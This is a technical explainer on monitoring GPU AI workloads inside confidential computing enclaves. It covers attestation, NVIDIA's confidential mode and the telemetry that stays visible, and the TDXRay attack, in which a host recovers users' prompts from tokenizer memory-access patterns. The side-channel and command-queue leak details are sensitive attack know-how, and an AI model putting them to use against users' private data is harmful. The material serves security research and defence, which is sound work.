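# Monitoring GPU Workloads Inside Confidential Computing Enclaves

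## What confidential computing hides and what monitoring needs

Confidential computing lets software run on a machine without the machine's owner being able to read the data it handles. Encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but an ordinary processor needs data in readable form to compute on it, and anyone with enough control over the machine can then read it too. In confidential computing, the processor sets aside a region of memory that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter, and it gives outsiders signed evidence of the software running there.

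Chipmakers first built confidential computing into CPUs. NVIDIA brought it to GPUs, the chips that train and run most large AI models, with its Hopper generation and kept it in the later Blackwell generation (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). According to *OTRO* (2026), Meta, Microsoft and Google are building AI services on it, partly because purely mathematical alternatives, such as computing on data without decrypting it, are too slow for a live conversation. The slowdown from confidential computing depends heavily on the setup. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a loss of about 1 to 3% when a well-configured server answers prompts and 10 to 13% when eight GPUs train a model. They attribute the 30 to 40% losses with stock software to avoidable settings.

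Confidential computing hides a workload from honest administrators as well as dishonest ones, but someone still has to notice a failing GPU, bill for its use, catch abuse, and in some cases show a government what the machine is doing.

### The path of a prompt

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a medical test. On an ordinary service, the app encrypts the question for its trip across the internet. The provider's software then decrypts it and forwards it to a server that runs the model. From there on, the question is plain text in the server's main memory, on the link between CPU and GPU, and on the GPU itself. Asad and Grunseid list what is exposed at this stage: the prompt, the answer as the model generates it, the intermediate results the model keeps for the conversation so far, and the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). The host operating system can read all of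 it, as can the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) and someone with physical access. The answer remains readable until the provider encrypts it for the return trip.

The AI company Cohere documents a different route for its Model Vault Encrypted service. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, a small program on the customer's side first checks what the server is running and obtains a public encryption key from it. The matching private key exists only inside the server's protected memory. The customer's program encrypts the prompt with the public key, so the load balancer, which spreads requests over many servers, forwards text that it cannot read. Software decrypts the prompt only inside the protected machine. The prompt then crosses to the GPU over a separately encrypted link, which Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management* covers, and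 the server encrypts the answer before it leaves. The medical question is therefore readable only on the user's device, inside the protected part of the CPU's memory and on the GPU.

A service can use the same hardware and protect its users' data much less, because that protection depends on where prompts are decrypted. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a design in which the provider decrypts prompts when they arrive and then passes them into the protected machine. This design can hide the model's weights from the provider, but the provider can still read users' data.

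### Enclaves and the trust boundary

The protected region is an *enclave*, or trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel's early version, SGX, protected a single program. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) attributes SGX's limited adoption to complex development, poor software compatibility and slower performance. Newer designs, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. This *confidential virtual machine* runs unmodified software and can use terabytes of memory, which suits large models. The operator's system that runs it is the *host*, and the confidential virtual machine is the *guest*. An NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode becomes part of the guest's enclave.

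The *trust boundary* encloses the hardware and software that can access unencrypted data. Cohere's *Security Model* places the host, the hypervisor, the network and Cohere's own staff outside it. A customer must still trust the CPU and GPU makers, their firmware, the process that builds the software, and every program inside the guest. Some of the firmware is closed source, so a customer can confirm its version but can't inspect its code.

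Protecting a whole virtual machine is convenient, but it puts more software inside the boundary, and any of that software may offer a way in. Schambach and colleagues give an example involving Kubernetes, a system many operators use to start and schedule programs across a fleet of servers. A Kubernetes administrator can use a routine command to open a session inside a confidential virtual machine and act there with full privileges. Memory encryption does not prevent this, because the administrator comes in through the guest's own management interface. *ENCLAVEX* addresses the problem by giving decryption keys only to a checked application and switching off the functions that would let an administrator copy that application's memory.

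The operator can also stop the machine, cut its network or refuse to run the job, and confidential computing does not prevent this.

### Attestation, step by step

A remote user cannot inspect the machine and relies instead on *attestation*, in which the hardware signs a report on what it is, how it is configured and which software it started. *RFC 9334*, a 2023 Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the standard roles. The machine produces evidence, a *verifier* checks it, and a relying party acts on the result, for instance by sending a prompt. One party may fill two of these roles.

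1. **Root key.** The manufacturer embeds a secret key in the chip and issues a certificate that vouches for the matching public key.
2. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of the next layer before running it. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
3. **Challenge.** The verifier sends a *nonce*, a fresh random number.
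4. **Signed report.** The hardware puts the fingerprints, the security settings and the nonce into a report, and signs it with a key that traces back to the root key. The report can also carry a public encryption key that the enclave has just generated.
5. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, looks for its own nonce, and compares the fingerprints with the expected values for approved software.
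6. **Release of keys.** If everything matches, the user's program starts to encrypt prompts with the enclave's public key. The model owner's key server can likewise send the enclave the key that unlocks the weights.

The nonce prevents an operator from saving a good report, loading different software and replaying the old report. The public key in step 4 protects against an operator that forwards a genuine report but keeps the connection for itself, because that operator would receive only text it cannot decrypt.

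The GPU has its own root key and signs its own report. Schambach and colleagues describe how the verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from that report, fetches NVIDIA's list of correct fingerprints for those versions, and compares each one with the corresponding fingerprint in the report. Intel advises checking the CPU and GPU together because the GPU depends on the CPU's enclave to establish trust and to manage the data passing between them.

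Step 6 has commercial uses beyond privacy. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a company that has spent millions of dollars training a specialised model and wants to license it to a customer who will run it on their own machines. The company ships the weights encrypted, and its key server releases the key only to an enclave running a specific version of a specific program. A developer at the customer's firm therefore cannot write another program to extract the weights.

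Attestation usually covers only what the machine loaded at launch, so a valid report doesn't show what the software has done since. Confidential AI found that two groups of programs on the same server produced identical attestations while running different code, because Kubernetes had started both after the measurement. The company had to add a second identity check. Approved code can also mishandle data. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, confidential computing does not prevent an application from logging its users' prompts. Attestation also depends on the signing keys staying secret, since anyone who extracts one can forge reports.

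### The parties and their interests

Model owners and their customers often disagree about where a model should run. Companies with valuable models prefer to run them on their own servers to avoid handing over the weights, while customers with sensitive data prefer to run the models in-house to avoid sending that data out. NVIDIA markets its confidential mode as a way to satisfy both. Monitoring brings in more parties, and their interests only partly overlap.

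| Party | Wants hidden | Wants to see |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud operator | Details of its systems that would help an attacker | Faults, capacity, use for billing |
| Model owner | Weights and architecture | Proof that only approved software loads the weights |
| User | Prompts and outputs | Proof of which software handles them |
| Auditor | Its test material, and secrets the company has shared with it | Systems, records and compute use, in enough depth to check the company's claims |
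| Regulator | Detection methods that an operator could learn to evade | Whether chips do what their operator has declared |

The operator benefits from being unable to read its customers' data. It can promise them confidentiality without asking for their trust, and a dishonest employee can't leak the data.

Auditors and regulators have the least clear place in this arrangement. NVIDIA's trust model assigns rights and duties to seven parties, from the model provider to the end user, but does not include an auditor or a regulator. It does allow that sensitive deployments may call for a third-party audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for access that is deep enough to satisfy the auditor and secure enough to reassure the company being audited. It also says that accounting for a company's computing is technically hard, and that less demanding audits will probably have to accept the company's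 figures without verifying them.

Regulators are in a similar position. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

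### Four levels of observation

What an outsider might observe falls roughly into four levels, from the condition of the machine up to the words that pass through it.

*Machine health* covers faults, temperature warnings, firmware versions and whether a GPU responds. An operator uses it to pull a failing machine out of service without accessing the customer's data. Exposing this information carries a modest risk because, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, an attacker who learns that a device runs weak firmware can target it.

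*Coarse telemetry* consists of readings such as power draw, utilization, memory use and network traffic. Cloud companies already collect much of it for billing and fraud detection. The same readings can be used for *workload classification*, which is inferring what kind of job a GPU is running. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using power, network and processor readings from a computing centre that cooperated. Nobody had systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work.

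A *side channel* is a signal, such as timing, power or memory activity, that reveals protected information without anyone reading the information itself. For example, the owner of a home router cannot read the encrypted traffic passing through it, but a steady stream of large packets all evening suggests that somebody is watching a film. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clipped a current probe to a single NVIDIA GPU and told training apart from other work with 97% accuracy, without any help from the software on the machine. A competitor can use the same method to learn whatever a regulator can.

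*Performance counters* are hardware registers that count fine-grained events, such as instructions executed or bytes loaded. Programmers use them to find out why code is slow. Ansari discusses a proposal to use the existing counters on NVIDIA's H100 to measure how much computing a chip has done, but considers it the weakest of three metering designs against a determined cheat, because firmware can access the counters and they were not designed to resist tampering. Such detailed counts can also let an observer infer what a customer's program is doing, so enclaves generally disable the counters, as does NVIDIA's confidential mode.

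The last level is *content*, meaning prompts, outputs and any logs that quote them. Only content lets a reviewer see directly that a user asked for help with a crime or that a model gave a dangerous answer. It is also what the enclave exists to protect. Once a provider stores prompts, courts can subpoena them, thieves can steal them, and the provider can leak them or train on them, according to an announcement of the OpenPCC privacy standard on the Cloud Security Alliance website.

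The same kind of reading may come from either side of the trust boundary, and its source affects how far anyone can rely on it. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* separates host metrics, such as the health of the GPU as a device, from guest metrics, such as response time and application errors. The operator collects host metrics whether or not the customer agrees. Guest metrics leave the enclave only if software inside sends them, so a verifier who uses them has to trust that software.

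### The central difficulty

NVIDIA's operations guide recommends "enough signal to debug availability, not enough to reconstruct confidential payloads". This is a reasonable goal, and probably easy to meet when monitoring machine health. It is harder to meet when monitoring the workload, because the work a language model does depends partly on the text it receives. A longer answer takes more steps, keeps the GPU busy for longer and moves more data through memory. The same trace could well be a starting point both for a regulator checking whether a GPU is training a model and for a snoop trying to learn about one customer's conversation. The snoop needs a more detailed trace, but the hardware doesn't mark how much detail is enough for that.

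Much of the information useful for monitoring falls outside the formal guarantees of confidential computing. Cohere's security page lists side channels and the timing and size of messages as remaining risks. NVIDIA's trust model does not cover side channels, and *ENCLAVEX* excludes them from the attacks it is designed to withstand.

A designer can make the readings less detailed, for instance by reporting hourly averages, but the auditor then loses detail along with the attacker. Restricting the readings to one party keeps the detail but requires trusting that party. The check can also run inside the enclave and send out only its result. This protects the data well, but outsiders must then trust code whose inputs they cannot see.

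## NVIDIA's confidential mode: which GPU readings stay visible

NVIDIA's confidential mode gives the host far less detail than an ordinary GPU would, and it switches off the most detailed measurements for everyone, including the customer whose job is running. Software inside the guest can still read coarser measurements, such as power draw and utilization, and the customer decides who else receives them.

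### How a GPU joins the guest

On an ordinary server, the host can change the GPU's registers, the small storage cells that hold settings and status, as well as read its memory. Confidential mode has to remove that access before the guest sends the GPU anything secret. Nertney and Mandakolathur outline the startup sequence for NVIDIA. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study from IBM Research and Ohio State University, fill in much of the detail from outside the company. The sequence runs roughly as follows:

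1. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it.
2. The GPU starts from code fixed in the chip. Each stage checks NVIDIA's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it, so altered firmware does not load.
3. A firewall on the GPU closes most of its registers and most of its memory to the host.
4. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the guest, agrees on a shared secret with the GPU's firmware. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method for settling on a key over a line that others can read. From this secret they derive the session keys, 44 of them on an H100, with separate keys for different parts of the GPU and different directions of travel.
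5. A verifier in the guest requests the GPU's attestation report and checks it. The guest then marks the GPU as ready, and the driver starts to accept jobs.

When the guest shuts down, the GPU discards the keys and wipes its memory before the next customer arrives.

NVIDIA (2025) explains in its August release notes that a user can set the "ready" mark by hand, without any attestation. Anyone who wants to know whether a GPU is trustworthy therefore needs the checked attestation report, not just the mark.

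### Encrypted transfers and links

The CPU prevents devices, including the GPU, from reading the guest's private memory. The guest therefore exchanges data with the GPU through a *bounce buffer*, an area of shared memory that the host can also read. To send a prompt, the driver encrypts it and places it in the buffer. The GPU fetches the encrypted prompt and decrypts it inside its own protected memory. Answers travel the same way in reverse.

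The encryption method, AES-GCM, attaches a tag to each message, and an altered message fails the tag check. Each side also keeps its own count of messages and feeds the count into the encryption. If the host saves an old message and sends it again, the counts no longer match and the GPU rejects it.

Blackwell GPUs also have hardware that can avoid the bounce buffer. Under two standards, TDISP and IDE, the guest can accept the GPU as a trusted device, and the GPU then reads the guest's memory directly over an encrypted link. The CPU and any switch between it and the GPU must also support this. Software support has lagged behind the hardware. Gu and colleagues date the first pieces in the Linux kernel to February 2026, and Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that the feature was not yet shipping on the system they tested.

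Whether traffic between GPUs is encrypted depends on the GPU generation. For larger models, Hopper has a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives one guest eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them. This mode encrypts traffic between CPU and GPU but leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted for speed. Anyone who could tap the links between GPUs could read the data, so the switches must be inside the trust boundary, and attestation covers them along with the GPUs.

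Blackwell encrypts the links between GPUs, which allows the switches to stay outside the trust boundary, as NVIDIA's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* explains. Customers had to wait for this feature because the August 2025 software gave each Blackwell guest only one GPU. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the first general release of its Confidential Containers design, available by May 2026, list B200 guests with several GPUs.

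### The threats NVIDIA counts

Nertney and Mandakolathur divide possible attacks into those that confidential mode should stop and those that it does not address.

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Software attacks | Sophisticated physical attacks |
| Basic physical attacks, such as a device that records traffic between CPU and GPU | Denial of service, such as cutting the machine's power or network |
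| Loading old, flawed software | |
| Attacks on the encryption | |
| Replaying or restoring old data | |

The distinction between basic and sophisticated physical attacks matters a lot here, and researchers have since attacked confidential machines with fairly cheap equipment. Like NVIDIA's trust model, the list leaves out side channels such as timing and power draw. The white paper's passage headed "Side-Channel Attacks" instead covers the server's management controller, which gives administrators a separate way to access the server.

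### What the host can still read

The management controller is a small, separate computer on the server's motherboard with its own network connection. Technicians use it to maintain machines remotely, even when the main system has crashed. On an ordinary server, it can restart the machine, update firmware, and read a GPU's temperature and performance counters, so an attacker who took it over would have nearly full control of the server.

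In confidential mode, the GPU blocks every path from the controller to customer data and limits the controller's other access to what Nertney and Mandakolathur call an "anonymous card health-only level of detail". They do not list the readings that qualify, but the phrase suggests enough detail to find and replace a failing card, but not enough to tell what the card is working on. Confidential mode also disables JTAG, a hardware connection engineers use for debugging.

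The host can also reach the GPU through the ordinary PCIe connection between the GPU and the CPU. Gu and colleagues measured how much of this access the firewall blocks by reading the whole 16-megabyte address window that exposes an H100's registers, four bytes at a time, once in each mode. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of about 4.2 million reads returned a value. In confidential mode, only 1,042 did, or 0.02%, and nearly all the rest returned zero. Because of the zeros, an attacker also can't tell a protected register from an empty address.

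NVIDIA has published little about what the remaining 1,042 fields hold, and Gu and colleagues ask it to explain why the host needs them. How much the host can learn depends more on whether any of these fields change with each request than on how many there are, so the count is only partly reassuring.

An operator who manages servers with Kubernetes also sees status labels that show the mode they requested, the GPU's current mode, and whether the server is ready for confidential jobs. NVIDIA's software sets the last label to "true" whenever confidential mode is on, so the label reflects only that setting and can't replace attestation.

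### Counters off, and the mode that turns them on

NVIDIA disables the performance counters in full confidential mode, which prevents both spies and programmers from using them. Some researchers would also like to use the counters as evidence of what a GPU has run.

Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, still starts inside a confidential guest but disables its tracing of GPU work. They also found that the usual function for timing a GPU task becomes unreliable and can return a negative duration. Bad timings can affect performance as well as debugging. Some AI software times several versions of a routine at startup and keeps the fastest, so it may choose a slow one if the timings are wrong.

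Asad and Grunseid describe the timing restriction as a deliberate defence against timing side channels. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA instead lists the function as currently unsupported and says a later release might enable it. Programs in the guest can still time their own work, though less conveniently, by reading a clock register on the GPU or measuring how long the whole job takes.

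NVIDIA provides a developer mode, CC-DevTools, for programmers who need the performance counters. NVIDIA's own accounts differ on whether security protections stay on in this mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that encryption and bounce buffers stay on while the counters become available, but an NVIDIA blog post describes the mode as running "with security protections disabled and performance counters enabled". It is therefore safest to keep secret data off a GPU in developer mode.

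The operator can change the GPU's mode because the commands to do so come from the host. A dishonest operator could start a GPU in developer mode, hand it to a customer and try to profile the customer's job. The customer can detect this through attestation. According to the release notes, the attestation report identifies a GPU in developer mode, and the attestation fails. But developer mode also sets the "ready" mark automatically, so a customer who checked only that mark would not detect the problem.

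NVIDIA may be making devtools mode harder to enable. An older setup guide listed three settings for Kubernetes administrators: on, off and devtools. The current draft, available in June 2026, omits devtools and lists on, off and the Protected PCIe mode for Hopper.

### NVML and DCGM inside the guest

NVIDIA has two main monitoring tools. NVML is a library that programs use to query a GPU, and it supplies the figures for the nvidia-smi command. DCGM is built for data centers and collects readings from many GPUs at once.

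NVML works inside the guest and has some functions specific to confidential computing. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions* cover whether confidential and developer modes are on, whether the GPU is accepting jobs, how much memory it protects, and how it secures links to other GPUs. A program can also fetch the attestation report through NVML. These readings describe how the GPU is protected and contain almost no information about the job.

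Ordinary telemetry evidently stays visible as well. Asad and Grunseid report power draw, utilization and memory use for their confidential runs. With 16 simultaneous requests to a 120-billion-parameter model, a confidential B200 drew 545 watts at 68% utilization. But they found that earlier jobs could leave a confidential GPU in a bad state where it reported 100% utilization while doing less work. One early run seemed to show a 16% slowdown on a job whose true slowdown was 2%. After that, they restarted the machine before every measurement.

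NVIDIA's GPU Operator, a package that installs GPU software across a Kubernetes cluster, puts DCGM on ordinary servers but not on confidential ones. An early NVIDIA guide, *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata*, describes this arrangement, as do the guide for version 25.10, *Early Access*, and a draft of the successor documentation that NVIDIA had posted by March 2026.

The reason is probably how the guest gets its GPU. The host attaches the GPU to a generic driver that passes it through to a virtual machine. NVIDIA's driver, which DCGM needs, runs only in the guest. A customer who wants DCGM's readings would have to install DCGM there, adding another program inside the trust boundary. The operator also cannot leave a few GPUs on the same machine out of confidential mode to monitor them normally, because NVIDIA requires all GPUs on a host to be in that mode.

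It is less certain whether DCGM's finer figures, such as how fully a job occupies the GPU's cores, stay visible. According to NVIDIA, DCGM gets them on Hopper and later GPUs from a part of NVML called GPM. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* that GPM calculates its figures from hardware counters that run continuously. It takes a sample at most once every 100 milliseconds and does not expose the raw counts. If the lockout covers all hardware counters, these figures should disappear in full confidential mode, but this is an inference from the design, so a customer who depends on them should test for them first.

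The table sets out who can read what in full confidential mode.

| Signal | Host | Guest | Remote verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Card health, through the management controller | Yes, including memory faults | Firmware versions and settings at the time of the report |
| NVML telemetry | No, while the guest has the GPU | Yes: protection status, power, utilization, memory use | Only what the guest sends |
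| Performance counters | No | No, except in developer mode | No, but the report shows developer mode |
| Memory contents | Encrypted data in shared buffers, with some readable labels | Yes | No, only fingerprints of firmware and settings |

The remote verifier's column has few entries. To find out how hard the GPU has worked since the attestation report, an auditor needs readings from the guest or measurements from outside the machine.

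### What outside researchers could check

Most of this design is closed. NVIDIA publishes the source code of some drivers, but not the GPU's firmware or the main parts of CUDA, the software AI programs use to run on the GPU. Gu and colleagues studied the design on a server with an AMD processor and one H100 assigned to the guest. They added logging to the open drivers, loaded modified libraries to observe the closed software from outside, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents.

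Even so, Gu and colleagues couldn't settle some basic facts. For example, an NVIDIA talk and the patents named different internal GPU processors as the one that handles attestation. They point out that this doesn't affect security, since both processors lie within the trust boundary. The discrepancy does show how much outsiders have to accept without being able to verify it.

The main experiments followed data between the guest and the GPU. The clearest leak was in the queues that carry management commands. The driver encrypts the content of each command but leaves its metadata readable, including queue positions and the number of slots it fills. The slot count can be enough to guess the type of command.

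An attacker on the host first has to find these queues in a very large memory. This is easy because the table that lists their locations begins with its own address, so the attacker can check memory one page at a time until a page starts with its own address. Changing the queue positions might then let the attacker make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, though encryption prevents the attacker from writing new ones.

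Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GPU's control processor over the life of one guest. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so someone watching the queue could tell large transfers from small ones. The host can also see a pointer move each time the GPU logs a memory fault, but Gu and colleagues consider the risk low because faults are rare.

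The driver signs its commands to erase freed GPU memory, so the host can read them but can't alter them. The signal that reports the erasure as finished is another weakness, because nothing protects it from tampering. The queue that sets up the automatic movement of memory between CPU and GPU has a similar gap, although signatures on the commands should stop the GPU from running forged ones.

CUDA's own transfers matter most, because they carry the prompts, the weights and the programs that process them. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA collect encryption keys but could not follow the data through its closed code, so they rated the protection of this path as unknown. Asad and Grunseid later copied 8.25 gibibytes from a B200 GPU to the CPU and counted 8.44 gibibytes passing through the decryption routine. This is indirect evidence that bulk data travels encrypted, but it doesn't show whether smaller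 items, such as the instructions that accompany each task, are encrypted too.

In these experiments, the host learned when commands arrived, roughly how large some transfers were, and when the driver cleared memory, but the experiments exposed no prompts or weights. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the labels and evening out the timing. They tested two driver versions from the 550 and 570 series, so later releases may behave differently.

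### What the protection costs

The overhead figures come mainly from Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential AI and so have an interest in the technology's success, but their method is careful. They used one server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight B200 GPUs, and ran every job twice on the same disks and GPUs, once with confidential computing on both CPU and GPU and once without.

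| Job | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| 1 GPU, Qwen3-8B, stock software | 34 to 39% less output |
| 1 GPU, Qwen2.5-72B, patched software, up to 32 requests at once | Less than 1% |
| 8 GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% less output |
| 4 GPUs, same model and answer length | 1.5% less output |
| 8 GPUs, same model, answers of 256 tokens | 14% less output |
| 8 GPUs, training a 41-billion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers | 13% more time per step |
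| 8 GPUs, training the same model in 8-bit numbers | 24% more time per step |

The cause of the delay was harder to find than its size, because confidential mode had switched off the tools for tracing it. Asad and Grunseid wrote a small test program that left out the AI software and timed the most basic operations. Sending the GPU one task took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, while waiting for the GPU to finish took about the same time in both. The delay therefore came from the encrypted channel that carries commands to the GPU.

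Running a language model requires many such commands. In the test program, producing one token for each of eight simultaneous requests took 181 separate tasks, and this step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode. When the program recorded all the tasks in advance and sent them as a single package, the step took only 1.04 times as long, which shows that the arithmetic on the GPU had barely slowed.

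Asad and Grunseid then checked the explanation against a real server, where confidential mode added 2.28 milliseconds to each step. At about 12 microseconds per command, that delay equals roughly 185 commands, which matches the number the server was sending. The 12 microseconds is a minimum, and the figure rose to about 31 on a guest with eight GPUs. Timing individual commands required a debug mode that slows the GPU, so they used those runs only to locate the delay and took the speed figures from other runs.

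With several GPUs, encrypting the links between them causes a separate slowdown. It reduces bandwidth by 10 to 18% and increases the time for a small message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Better software can avoid most of the delay from commands, but the slowdown from link encryption remains whenever GPUs have to exchange a lot of data, as they do in training.

NVIDIA's own figures are similar. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of the fourteen settings tested lost 2% or less of normal output. Losses ranged from 1.0 to 7.5% in these tests, which used a 397-billion-parameter model on newer B300 GPUs.

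These slowdowns also change the telemetry. On the single GPU with stock software and 64 simultaneous requests, confidential mode cut utilization from 74% to 57% and power from 687 to 543 watts, because the GPU spent more time waiting. On eight GPUs with patched software, utilization rose in the cases where output fell, because the GPUs were busy encrypting their traffic to one another. An observer who learned to read power and utilization on ordinary GPUs could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much work a confidential one is doing.

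## TDXRay: recovering prompts from an encrypted machine's activity

Software on the CPU converts a prompt into numbers before it reaches the GPU, and NVIDIA's confidential mode does not hide that step from the host. In *TDXRay*, a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues used this step to recover users' prompts from confidential virtual machines running on Intel TDX, without decrypting any memory. The attacker is the host, either a dishonest cloud operator or an intruder who has taken over the operator's system. The attack works entirely in software and needs no help from the guest.

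### Why tokenization gives the words away

A language model works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer cuts the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's number in a table. Llama 3.2's table has 128,256 entries and Gemma 3's has 262,144. The table usually stays in the same place in memory while the program runs, so the tokenizer reads the same locations each time it looks up a given word.

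TDX encrypts the contents of those locations but does not fully hide which ones the guest is using. The host still manages the guest's memory, for instance when moving the guest to another server, and the controls it uses can reveal which *page* (a block of 4,096 bytes) the guest accesses. A page holds about 59 of Llama's tokens on average, so the page alone leaves many possible tokens. But the host and guest also share the CPU's cache, a small, fast store for recently used data, and the host can use traces of the guest's activity there to narrow the location to 64 bytes.

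It is a bit like watching through a window as someone looks up words in a dictionary. The observer can't read the entries, but with a copy of the same edition they can work out the words from the page numbers and positions.

The attacker needs the model's vocabulary but not its weights, so encrypting the weights does not prevent the attack. Companies that adapt a public model usually keep its public vocabulary. A fully private vocabulary would defeat the attack in its present form, but few developers build one. The attacker also has to find the table in the guest's memory. Finding it took about six hours in the tests, and the location stayed valid until the program restarted.

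### How much the host recovered

Hornetz and colleagues studied the underlying leaks on three generations of Intel server processors: the Xeon Silver 4510, the Xeon Gold 6526Y and the Xeon 6736P. They tested prompt recovery on the 6736P, using the one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The models ran in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running open models.

In the main test, the guest received 500 one-sentence questions from a public dataset, and the host observed each question only once. The raw result mixed the prompt with other fragments that the tokenizer had looked up, so a commercial language model picked out the prompt. The similarity score is 100% minus the number of single-character changes needed to correct the recovered text, expressed as a percentage of the longer text's length.

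A second test used 500 invented customer profiles, and here the researchers searched the raw result for exact matches without any cleaning up.

| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 | 14 |
| Profiles with card number, expiry date and security code all exact | 79.2% | 93.6% |
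| Profiles with Social Security number exact | 90.8% | 99.8% |

Many of the failures were minor. With Llama, for example, the full stop in "Ave." was often recovered as a slash, which counts as a failed address even though an attacker could still use it. Tokenizing a question under observation took 62 milliseconds on average with Llama and 346 with Gemma, so a user would hardly notice the delay.

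The conditions favoured the attacker because the guest had a single processor core and the researchers fixed the processor's speed to reduce noise. Prompts would probably be harder to recover from a commercial server that handles many at once, but they did not test one. They also expect a model's answers to leak, because the server uses another table to turn numbers back into text, but they did not try to recover any.

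### Why a confidential GPU does not help

Tokenization normally runs entirely on the CPU, so the host can observe the lookups before the encrypted link carries anything to the GPU. Hornetz and colleagues argue this from the order of the steps. They ran their models only on the CPU and did not test the claim with a confidential GPU. The argument seems sound, since the GPU plays no part in the step that leaks.

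Moving the tokenizer onto the GPU would hide the lookups, because the host can't observe access to the GPU's own memory. *OTRO* reports that an attempt at this made tokenization about 632 times slower. GPUs are fast when many calculations follow the same steps, but a tokenizer takes a different path for each word.

### Intel's position

Intel's threat model for TDX excludes side channels through shared parts of the processor, such as caches. Intel's April security announcement, *TDXRay* (2026), describes the attack as relying on "architecturally permitted observation" and says that guest software can prevent it by following Intel's guidelines. AMD and Arm also exclude page and cache activity from their threat models for confidential virtual machines.

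Intel is right that the encryption held and that better software could close this leak, but application developers would have to do much of the work. Cryptographers know how to write code whose memory use doesn't depend on secret data, but they usually apply the technique to small, specialised libraries. An AI service contains far more code, most of it written for speed. Attestation does not solve the problem either, because it confirms which tokenizer is running but not whether that tokenizer leaks.

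### Remedies and their cost

The most developed remedy is an *oblivious* table, which makes every lookup look the same from outside. Hornetz and colleagues tried an existing design with Llama's vocabulary and found that each lookup took 53 to 369 times as long. They still consider the slowdown acceptable for short prompts, because a lookup takes only microseconds, far less than running the model. However, they timed the lookups in isolation, on a desktop processor.

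*OTRO* gives less encouraging figures for a similar design in a complete service, with a TDX guest and an H100 GPU. The tokenizer became 19.3 times slower, and users waited 3.1 times as long for the first token of the answer on average, and 5.1 times as long in the worst case.

The faster method in *OTRO* stores the table in a secret random order. Reading the same location twice would reveal a repeated word, so the tokenizer keeps recently used entries in a short list and scans the whole list at every lookup. If the entry is already there, the tokenizer reads a dummy location instead. After a set number of lookups, it must reshuffle the table, which is slow. But a tokenizer's table never changes, so the server can hold several copies in different orders and reshuffle one while another is in use. The server also splits long prompts into chunks, so the GPU can process one chunk while the CPU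 tokenizes the next.

With this method, the first token arrived as quickly as with an unprotected tokenizer for production-sized prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The host can still see the length of the prompt and how long it takes to process.

Hardware changes could protect more than the tokenizer. Hornetz and colleagues suggest letting a guest switch off the host's page controls when it doesn't need them, and redesigning the cache so that the host can't detect the guest's data there. Both changes would need Intel's cooperation, and the cache redesign would also need new chips. Nobody outside Intel can test either change on current processors.

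A guest could also watch for signs of the attack, which causes extra cache misses and extra page faults (interruptions that occur when a program touches a page it can't currently use). TDX lets a guest read its own CPU performance counters, so a monitor inside the guest could measure the normal rates and raise an alarm when they jump. NVIDIA's confidential mode doesn't let the guest read its GPU counters. The monitor could send out only the alarm, so little extra information would leave the enclave.

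Hornetz and colleagues only propose this monitor, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. It would have to distinguish spying from legitimate host work that uses the same page controls, such as moving the guest to another server. It would also have to react quickly, because the host needs to observe a prompt only once, and tokenizing a short one takes a fraction of a second. It might be more useful for detecting the attack's long preparation stage than for protecting an individual prompt.

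### Measuring leakage before deployment

Developers can look for such leaks before customers send any data. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source toolkit that does this for AMD's SEV-SNP. The developer runs the application on their own machine and acts as the malicious host. The toolkit records the guest's memory activity for known inputs and trains a classifier to predict the input from the recording. The developer then tests the classifier on new recordings. Recording slowed one test program about 1,200-fold, which is tolerable for a check done in advance.

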